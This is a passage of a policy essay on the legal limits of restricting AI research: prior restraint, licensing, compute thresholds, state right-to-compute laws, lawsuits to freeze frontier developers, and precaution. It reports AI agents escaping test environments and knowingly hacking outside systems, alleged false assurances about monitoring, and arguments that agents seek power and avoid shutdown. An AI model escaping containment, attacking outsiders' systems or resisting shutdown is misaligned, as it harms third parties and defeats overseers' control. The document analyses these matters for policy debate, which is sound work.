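American courts are most hostile to prior restraint, a government order that stops people in advance from speaking or publishing, and they presume such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the government tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused to block publication. Mark and Scher take their test from that case. To be blocked, publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Justice Potter Stewart wrote those words in a concurring opinion, not for the whole court, but they are a good guide to how much a government has to prove.

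Suppose a researcher plans to publish a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computation, and officials fear that it will help someone build a superintelligence. They could easily argue that a takeover would be irreparable. It would be harder to argue that the damage would be immediate, because somebody would first have to adopt the method, find the chips and train a model, which might take months or years. The damage would also be rather indirect, since it would depend on other people's decisions and then on what their model did.

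"Surely" is the hardest part of Stewart's test to meet. An official who put the total risk of a takeover at 10% could attribute only a small part of that risk to any one paper. An expected-loss calculation would still give that small part great weight, but under Stewart's test, the size of a merely possible loss doesn't matter. There is good reason for this rule, because governments can always imagine a disaster that might follow from information they dislike, and a judge who multiplied small probabilities by enormous losses could justify almost any censorship.

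In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought the government would struggle to find evidence because AI had not yet shown destructive power comparable to that of nuclear weapons. The 2026 break-ins would help the government somewhat, since it could now show that agents have escaped from tests and attacked real companies. But no agent attempted a takeover, and a developer's careless testing is weak evidence for suppressing a paper written by someone else.

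### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress made information about the manufacture or use of nuclear weapons "restricted data" from the moment someone discovers it, a status lawyers call "born secret". The rule covers private scientists and academics as well as government laboratories. A 1954 revision extended it to weapon design, but also opened more of the research to industry and let officials declassify information that no longer posed an "undue risk". Mark and Scher think Congress could write a similar law for AI research.

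Only one court has directly considered whether the born-secret rule can justify stopping a publication. In 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to print an article titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to block the article, and he did. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage the right to free speech, but wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war that left nobody alive to exercise that right.

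This reasoning is much closer to that of people who fear an AI takeover than Stewart's test is. But it is a weak precedent, because no higher court decided whether the judge was right. While the case was on appeal, a small newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The episode shows that a judge may accept the argument when the feared loss is great enough, and that a restraint becomes useless once one person ignores it.

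The government would have a harder case with AI than with the hydrogen bomb article. No one disputed the bomb's power. Readers of the article would still have needed nuclear material, while a programmer can try out a published training method on rented chips. Officials have also rarely gone to court over leaks of restricted data, partly because a public trial can reveal more secrets.

Secrecy would be a poor defence against AI takeover even if judges allowed it. It might keep a dangerous method away from criminals or foreign rivals, but the laboratory that discovered it could keep using it, and outside researchers would be less likely to notice a problem. Both sides in the *Common Ground* statement thought rapid AI improvement in secret could be catastrophic. The Atomic Energy Act is therefore a better model for preventing misuse than for preventing a loss of control.

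### Licences and limits on training

A licensing requirement also makes people get permission before they act, but courts are more tolerant of it. Mark and Scher call a licence to release a model an administrative prior restraint. If the First Amendment applies, the licensing authority would have to follow clear standards and decide promptly. Developers would also need access to a court, where the government would have to justify any refusal.

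A rule that restricts particular content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, must usually pass "strict scrutiny", which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A rule that applies regardless of content faces "intermediate scrutiny", which requires only a substantial connection to an important interest. Preventing an AI catastrophe would surely count as an important interest, since courts have accepted saving energy as one.

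Limits on AI research might also survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organisations, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that preventing a possible future harm can be a compelling government interest. They still expect some judges to find loss of control over AI too abstract and to worry more readily about biological weapons.

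| Legal limit | How courts would probably treat it | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing or teaching a training method | Classic prior restraint, presumed unconstitutional | Proving direct, immediate and irreparable harm |
| Licence to release a model | Acceptable with procedural safeguards | Writing clear standards without a reliable test of alignment |
| Duty to block certain text, such as weapon recipes | Strict scrutiny if judges regard it as a rule about content | Blocking no more than necessary |
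| Ban on training above a compute threshold | Probably a rule about conduct, but no court has decided | Showing that the target is the use of machines, not ideas |

The last row is the least certain. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment protects AI development, an outright moratorium would come dangerously close to a classic prior restraint. But a compute threshold limits how long someone may run a large number of chips, regardless of the programmers' ideas, which they remain free to publish. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on research papers.

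A president could not easily impose any of this without Congress. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their powers. Mark and Scher find no existing agency with the power to license frontier AI or classify AI research.

Even a new agency would be slow. After officials draft a major rule, the White House budget office can take 90 days to review it, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can then take another 90. At the recent rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would nearly quadruple over the full 240 days these steps can take. The agency would also need separate approval before it could send standard questions to ten or more companies. Mark and Scher say this approval takes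 up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268.

They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure. That would help the agency keep up, but outsiders also discover badly drafted rules through public comment, and an agency with power over a whole field of research needs their criticism more than most agencies do.

### State laws protecting the use of computers

Montana passed a "right to compute" law in 2025. Under it, state and local restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is roughly strict scrutiny, and it applies even when the computing involves no speech. But the law also requires a risk management policy where an AI system controls critical infrastructure. In New Hampshire, legislators proposed adding a right to compute to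 the state constitution.

Such a law would make it harder for a state to limit training. Preventing a takeover is a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over whether a particular limit was necessary and narrow. A threshold that affected only a few enormous data centres might pass, but a rule like the one in ControlAI's British draft probably would not, because it could make a university team with a few rented chips criminally liable.

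But the protection has large gaps. Federal law overrides state law, so Montana could not shield its residents from an act of Congress. A state legislature can also repeal or override its own statute, which it could not do by ordinary legislation if the right were in the state's constitution. The words "lawful purposes" also leave room for a circular argument, since a state that made a kind of training illegal could then say that the purpose was no longer lawful.

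### A suit to freeze five developers

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued the country's leading AI developers in a California state court, seeking a halt to AI development that would not require a new law. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and the defendants were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The Alliance had wanted something milder than the Sanders and Casar bill, but it joined the suit within weeks of the bill's introduction.

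EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two orders the nonprofits want. The first would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day of the complaint. The second would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones, which is close to the ban on recursive self-improvement that Casar wants Congress to pass.

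The first order would be hard to apply because a new model may be better at programming and worse at translation, and a judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable" overall. The order would also preserve the companies' ranking as it stood on one day in November. Defendants that were behind could not catch up, but any company outside the suit, including every Chinese one, could overtake all five.

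The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an anonymous blog post, lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- attempts to build a superintelligence or artificial general intelligence
- deployment of advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
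- deployment of AI that breaks into outsiders' computers
- deployment of AI that its developers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the health or property of a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a river. Their claim about hacking fits existing law most easily, because breaking into computers is already illegal. No statute forbids building a superintelligence, so they must persuade the judge that trying to build one is itself unfair or a nuisance.

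### Executives' warnings as evidence

Much of the complaint consists of the defendants' statements about their own technology. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Two days before the suit, Anthropic had warned in a filing for its share offering that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

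These statements make it hard for the companies to dismiss the danger as their critics' fantasy. Their value as evidence for an injunction varies widely. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and it sounds like a joke. Amodei's 25% covers more than takeover, and it implies that he thinks things will probably go well. Companies also list even unlikely disasters in a share offering, partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits. None of the statements identifies a particular model likely to cause a particular harm.

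If a frank warning from an executive can become the main evidence in a suit to shut down a company's research, the company's lawyers will probably advise executives to stop giving warnings. Regulators and the public would then lose some of their best information about what the companies fear.

The plaintiffs also offer more concrete evidence, citing press reports that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. These incidents are better evidence that some agents are badly controlled than that all more capable models must be stopped.

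### Why a court might refuse

Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that the practice cost them money or property. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. This is a sensible strategy because the California Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending staff time to counter an unfair practice. The companies could reply that the Alliance diverted nothing, since warning people about AI is its ordinary work.

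The next obstacle is that the worst harm has not happened. Judges can stop a threatened nuisance, but they usually want good evidence that the damage is likely, and expert estimates of a 5% or 10% risk would not normally be enough. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were therefore cautious about whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster before it strikes. The argument from irreversibility is as strong here as in the debate over legislation, since nobody could sue after a takeover. But a judge, unlike a legislator, needs a legal rule that permits acting on a 10% risk.

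A judge may also think that a court should not make this decision. California courts sometimes decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex economic policy questions. A freeze on five of the world's leading AI developers would affect national security, trade and research far outside the state. The defendants can point out that Congress is considering several bills and that Democrats, who want more regulation, won control of it in November. They can also cite the White House accord on outside safety checks that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September, though it has no deadlines or penalties.

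The companies could also raise the First Amendment, which applies to court orders as well as statutes. Mark and Scher's distinction suggests that an order against training or deploying a model would be easier to defend than one against discussing how to build it. An order that stopped AI systems from directing research would fall in between.

The suit to halt AI development has one attraction for executives who say they would slow down if their rivals did. A court order would bind all five companies at once, without requiring them to make an agreement among themselves. That matters because four of them already face an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow down. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit, filed in September, claims the coordinated slowdown may have harmed the companies' paying subscribers.

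### California's suit against OpenAI

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court under the same Unfair Competition Law and also alleged a public nuisance. His case is much easier to make because it mostly concerns something that has already happened. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Bonta blames OpenAI for using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous.

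He also accuses OpenAI of deception. The company had assured customers and the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant monitoring, which he says was untrue. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents. A court can decide whether those assurances were misleading without forming an opinion about superintelligence.

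As attorney general, Bonta does not need to show that he lost money, and he can seek penalties that the nonprofits cannot. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from risky ones. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Its point about other laboratories is a fair reason for general legislation, but a weak defence to a claim that OpenAI misled its own customers.

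The two suits differ more about past incidents than about future risks. Bonta also cites current and former OpenAI employees who fear an irreversible loss of control, and he wants to prevent new incidents as well as punish old ones. Other states have gone further. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states that sued in October over harm to ChatGPT users want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

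The eight states' request would at first work as a ban, for the same reason that Aguirre's proposed wording for a federal law would. Florida's request is more practical because a judge could appoint outside inspectors to report on isolation, monitoring and incidents without deciding whether superintelligence should ever exist.

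## What a sober case against restriction must show

In a civil court, the burden of proof falls on the nonprofits that want to freeze AI development, so they lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. Legislatures have no such rule, and each side in the debate over AI takeover tends to assume that the burden falls on the other. Opponents of limits point out that nobody has shown a takeover will happen, while supporters respond that nobody has ruled one out.

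The case for a legal limit on AI research depends on five claims: dangerous systems may come soon, nobody can reliably control them, the loss would be permanent, milder measures would not suffice, and a law would work without unacceptable downsides. The case fails if any one of these is false, so an opponent should first say which claim they deny. Others then know what evidence would count. For example, rapid improvement in models counts against the view that dangerous systems are decades away, but not against the view that a ban is unenforceable. An opponent who doesn't specify a claim can switch objections whenever evidence undermines the current one.

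### Which combinations are enough

By the earlier formula, a limit is worth having if the expected loss it prevents is greater than all the harm it does. The risk must therefore be very small to count as low. Suppose a limit would remove the danger entirely but do as much harm as a million deaths. With eight billion lives at stake, it would be worth having at any risk above 1 in 8,000. An opponent who puts the risk at 1% would have to show that the limit does at least as much harm as 80 million deaths.

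Opponents of a limit therefore have to show both that the risk is low and that the limit itself would do real harm. In Persuasion, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, includes self-driving cars among the benefits at stake, because road accidents kill over a million people a year and he thinks automation could prevent most of those deaths. This is a good argument against stopping all AI research but a poor one against the draft treaty, which exempts self-driving cars. The same problem arises with medicine in Bostrom's figures for the harm from delay.

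However high the stakes, an opponent can defeat a proposed limit just by showing that it would not lower the risk. But this doesn't rule out other limits, since a worldwide treaty might work even if a British ban would not.

Those who prefer a milder measure, such as licensing or resilience, have to compare it with the strict limit. Suppose the risk is 5% with no new law, 1.1% with licensing and 1% with a ban. The ban then reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points more than licensing does, which saves eight million more lives in expectation. It is worth choosing only if that benefit outweighs its additional drawbacks.

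Finally, opponents might be wrong about the risk, so they need to explain how governments could correct the mistake. If there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a 90% chance that a government that waited would notice and act in time, waiting still leaves a 1% risk. Opponents also need evidence that governments could act in time, since Barnett argues that the window for acting is closing.

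| What an opponent establishes | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| The limit would not lower the risk | Yes, against that limit |
| A milder measure works about as well and costs less | Yes, but it commits the opponent to the milder measure |
| The risk is very low and the limit is costly | Yes, if the cost exceeds the expected loss |
| The risk is low for now and governments could still act later | Enough for waiting, but not for ruling out a limit for good |
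| The limit is costly | No, because a takeover might cost far more |
| Nobody knows how large the risk is | No, because it may be higher than people think |
| Governments could probably correct a mistake | No, unless the risk is also low or correction nearly certain |

### Science fiction, false alarms and profit

Some popular arguments, such as the claim that AI takeover comes from science fiction, do not establish anything in the table. An idea can appear in fiction and still be true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. Kaplan calls takeover a persistent trope, and *Scientific American*'s *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, which the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun wrote in 2019, discusses the murderous computers in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. None of the five steps depends on a film. Films may well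 distort public opinion, because people overrate dangers that come easily to mind, and that is a reason to give polls less weight.

The record of false alarms is somewhat better evidence. Recombinant DNA did not cause the feared epidemic, and many people now regard the early fears about genetically modified crops as exaggerated. Even so, a short record cannot rule out much. Suppose ten earlier alarms were all false and nobody knew anything else about the eleventh. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, would give it a chance of 1/(10 + 2), or about 8%, of being true. Ten false alarms are therefore far from enough to make an eleventh negligible, though the 8% is not an estimate of the risk from AI, about which people know much more. A record of human extinction warnings also cannot include one that came true, because nobody would be left to record it.

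The economist John Maynard Keynes thought people relied too heavily on the present as a guide to the future. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, applies this point to AI, arguing that the absence of horrific harm from earlier inventions is weak evidence that a new one won't cause it.

Other critics attribute the alarm to financial motives. LeCun has complained that people are "exploiting the fear about the technology", as TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* reports, and Kaplan thinks the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model gave the company free publicity before it sold shares. Such motives are a good reason not to take a company's word for how powerful its product is. They don't affect the arguments of academics who own no shares, and companies can also profit from reassuring people. Dario Amodei's warnings are also a risky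 way to advertise, since they have become evidence in a suit to halt his own company's research.

### Machines with no drive to dominate

LeCun's main argument deserves more attention because it denies a specific step in the case for AI takeover. He and Zador think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. They argue that intelligence is only a means of reaching goals. Natural selection gave animals the goal of survival, but AI systems did not evolve, so they have no survival instinct. As evidence, they cite two other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy, while males of both species fight over mates. They conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

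People who believe in instrumental convergence can accept nearly all of this. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so staying on is useful to it even without a survival instinct. LeCun and Zador write that AI can serve "whatever goals we set for it", but the worry is about what a system might do to achieve those goals.

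LeCun has since emphasized a different step. In April 2026 he told an audience that large language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as wanting a new kind of system that is "controllable and safe by design", unlike language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. If he is right, today's methods will never produce a superintelligence. If he is wrong and companies build one with those methods, his own criticism becomes a reason to worry, because he does not consider them safe by design.

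The philosopher David Thorstad has a better objection. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The takeover argument depends on the third claim, which Thorstad thinks nobody has established. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

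Thorstad also examines a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which seems to show that most agents would avoid being switched off. The theorem relies on counting possible outcomes. If an agent ranked eight outcomes at random, including being switched off, it would rank being switched off first only one time in eight. Thorstad replies that training does not choose goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but a decent person is still unlikely to harm her. The same counting would also imply, oddly, that if programmers replaced the "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counted sheep forever, most agents would choose to go there.

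Thorstad's evidence that modern systems have decent values is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for good moral reasons. But a model's answers in conversation are a poor guide to how it will act. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so knowing they were out of bounds. Their aims were modest, however, which fits Thorstad's view that agents can seek some power without wanting all of it.

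Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the idea that agents seek power by default, but he thinks it often predicts little unless we know what the agent wants. For example, whether a laboratory or a television station gives its owner more power depends on the owner's goals. The idea predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would be useful for almost any purpose. This is a problem for opponents of limits, because a superintelligence is the system most likely to have that chance.

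Thorstad has shown that supporters have not proved a step in their argument, but the step may still be true. He thinks the current level of political concern needs "a correspondingly strong argument". Whether the lack of such an argument is a reason to do nothing depends on who has the burden of proof.

### Precaution and the burden of proof

Regulators have debated this for decades as the precautionary principle. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) distinguishes weak and strong forms. The weak form holds that uncertainty does not justify inaction. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. In its strictest versions, nobody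 may go ahead until science shows that the damage will not occur.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, considers the weak form of the precautionary principle a truism. He rejects the strong form because regulating and leaving things alone both create risks, so a rule against unproven risks forbids both. A strict precautionary rule would stop anyone from building a superintelligence, because nobody can show that it would be safe. It would also stop governments from adopting the draft treaty, because nobody can show that airstrikes on another country's data centres would be safe, or that a long halt would not delay an important cure.

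The dispute often centers on a comparison with medicines. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a debate between Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, covers the limits of regulating AI the way the US Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, which requires companies to show that a drug is safe before selling it. A drug company can run a trial on a few volunteers, and if the drug is harmful, nobody else is affected. Nobody has an equivalent trial for superintelligence, so a duty to prove safety would be a ban for now, and its supporters should defend it as one.

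Sunstein supports a precautionary principle limited to catastrophes. One reason he gives in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) is that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. His 2024 essay discusses a version by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who thinks people should avoid the worst case when the threat is realistic, they have no reliable probabilities, they could hardly accept the worst outcome, and they care little about what they would give up. For example, if one option brought either $100 or a bullet, and another brought either $50 or a slap on the wrist, a person who knew nothing about the odds would be wise to choose the second.

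AI takeover fits the first two conditions fairly well, since expert estimates vary enormously and the outcome could be extinction. It usually fails the third. Sunstein thinks that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety, and he reminds regulators that the best cases may include "miracles". Yet he also thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. The case for a particular limit therefore depends heavily on how much of these gains it would give up.

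For harms that are irreversible and poorly understood, Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends paying for an "option" to prevent them later. *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes something similar for AI. Governments would avoid overregulating now but build the information, legal powers and expertise to regulate well if the need becomes clear. This takes years, so they would have to start early. Their progress so far is uneven. Bullock (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart. Opponents of restriction who argue that governments can correct a mistake later should be willing to fund the means of doing so.

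No single rule about the burden of proof suits every law. Sunstein's 2003 article suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence might justify research, stronger evidence disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. If neither side can make its case, a duty to report incidents should still pass, because it imposes little burden and is easy to repeal, but a law that threatens researchers with life imprisonment should not. Likewise, a developer that wants to publish a powerful model's weights, which nobody can take back, should have to make its case first.

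### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Supporters of limits could try to avoid the problem by pointing to the stakes. Sunstein thinks it is worth spending a lot of money to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, which is one expected death. A one-in-a-billion chance that all eight billion people die is eight expected deaths. If the calculation includes everyone who might live in the future, almost any chance seems to justify almost any sacrifice. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which the possibility of an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists.

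One problem is that nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, although the difference changes the answer a thousandfold. Another is that a ban also carries a tiny risk of disaster. Kaplan suggests that it might deprive humanity of the tools to deal with an asteroid or a plague. Sunstein also points out that a society that spent heavily to remove every conceivable catastrophe could have nothing left for much more likely dangers.

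People misjudge small risks in both directions. Zeckhauser and Sunstein write that people may value removing two dreadful risks almost equally even when one is twenty times as likely as the other. Yet Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, complains that policymakers give rare disasters too little attention. Army engineers had put the chance of a flood like the one that struck New Orleans in 2005 at 0.33% a year, which sounds negligible but comes to almost 10% over thirty years.

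Most supporters of a ban do not rely on tiny probabilities. MIRI (2026), the institute behind the draft treaty, calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Even the 2023 survey's median estimate of 5% is far from tiny. Comparing such estimates to Pascal's wager does not refute them.

The comparison is fairer when supporters defend a particular law. A British ban might lower the worldwide risk by one in a million, which would save 8,000 lives in expectation. But nobody can measure an effect that small, and the ban might instead raise the risk slightly by moving research to places where it is done less carefully. Supporters should claim only effects large enough to find evidence for.

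### What supporters owe in return

A limit needs a definite target. Kaplan objects that no clear test separates a superintelligence from today's systems, or research that leads to superintelligence from other research. This objection is strong against the American bill's list of precursors but weak against a compute threshold, because a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will exceed the threshold.

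The limit also needs a condition for ending it that somebody could meet and somebody else could judge. The British draft's ban on automated research has no such condition, and the American pause could end whether or not AI had become safer.

Evidence that a limit works is harder to provide because no government has tried a ban on superintelligence. Supporters could still test parts of the treaty before anyone signed it. A government could hide small clusters of chips and see how often inspectors found them. If inspectors usually failed, the treaty's allowance of sixteen chips would be unenforceable.

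Finally, supporters of a ban should give an honest account of the harm it would do. Advocates quoted in Reason promise that their measures "won't make much of a difference in most people's daily lives". Those measures include criminalising AI research, forbidding anyone to own more than eight advanced AI chips without oversight, and bombing rogue data centres. Most people own no such chips, so the promise may be literally true, but it leaves out the researchers who would lose their work and the risk of war. Scher and colleagues are more candid about the harm.

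### A narrow limit that could pass

Even Kaplan accepts some prohibitions, and he wants a clear international statement that using AI to design deadly new viruses is unacceptable. A narrow law could also address loss of control. It could apply only to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Before such a company let AI agents practise hacking with their usual safeguards off, an outside inspector would have to confirm that the test machines could not reach the internet. The company would have to stop the test if the agents found an unapproved way to communicate or escape. The law would expire after three years unless the legislature renewed it.

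This law has a definite target and an end date. There is some evidence it would work, since better isolation would probably have prevented the 2026 break-ins, and a duty to stop would have applied when OpenAI got its first warning in June. Opponents could hardly recommend voluntary isolation as a milder alternative, since that is what failed. The law would mean paying inspectors and delaying some security research, so it comes close to meeting Gardiner's condition that people give up little they care about. It would also be worth having just to prevent ordinary break-ins, so someone who thinks takeover is impossible could vote for it.

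A general ban on AI research would do much worse on the same tests. It would stop medical and safety research along with the dangerous work, and officials would have to decide what counted as AI. The break-ins are not evidence that so broad a rule is necessary. Only a substantial risk of takeover could justify that much harm, and the ban would have to reduce that risk.

The isolation required by the narrow law might not contain a superintelligence, which could find a flaw the inspector missed. People who expect such a system soon therefore have a reason to want more than isolation, but they would have to show that each further restriction would reduce the risk enough to justify its drawbacks.
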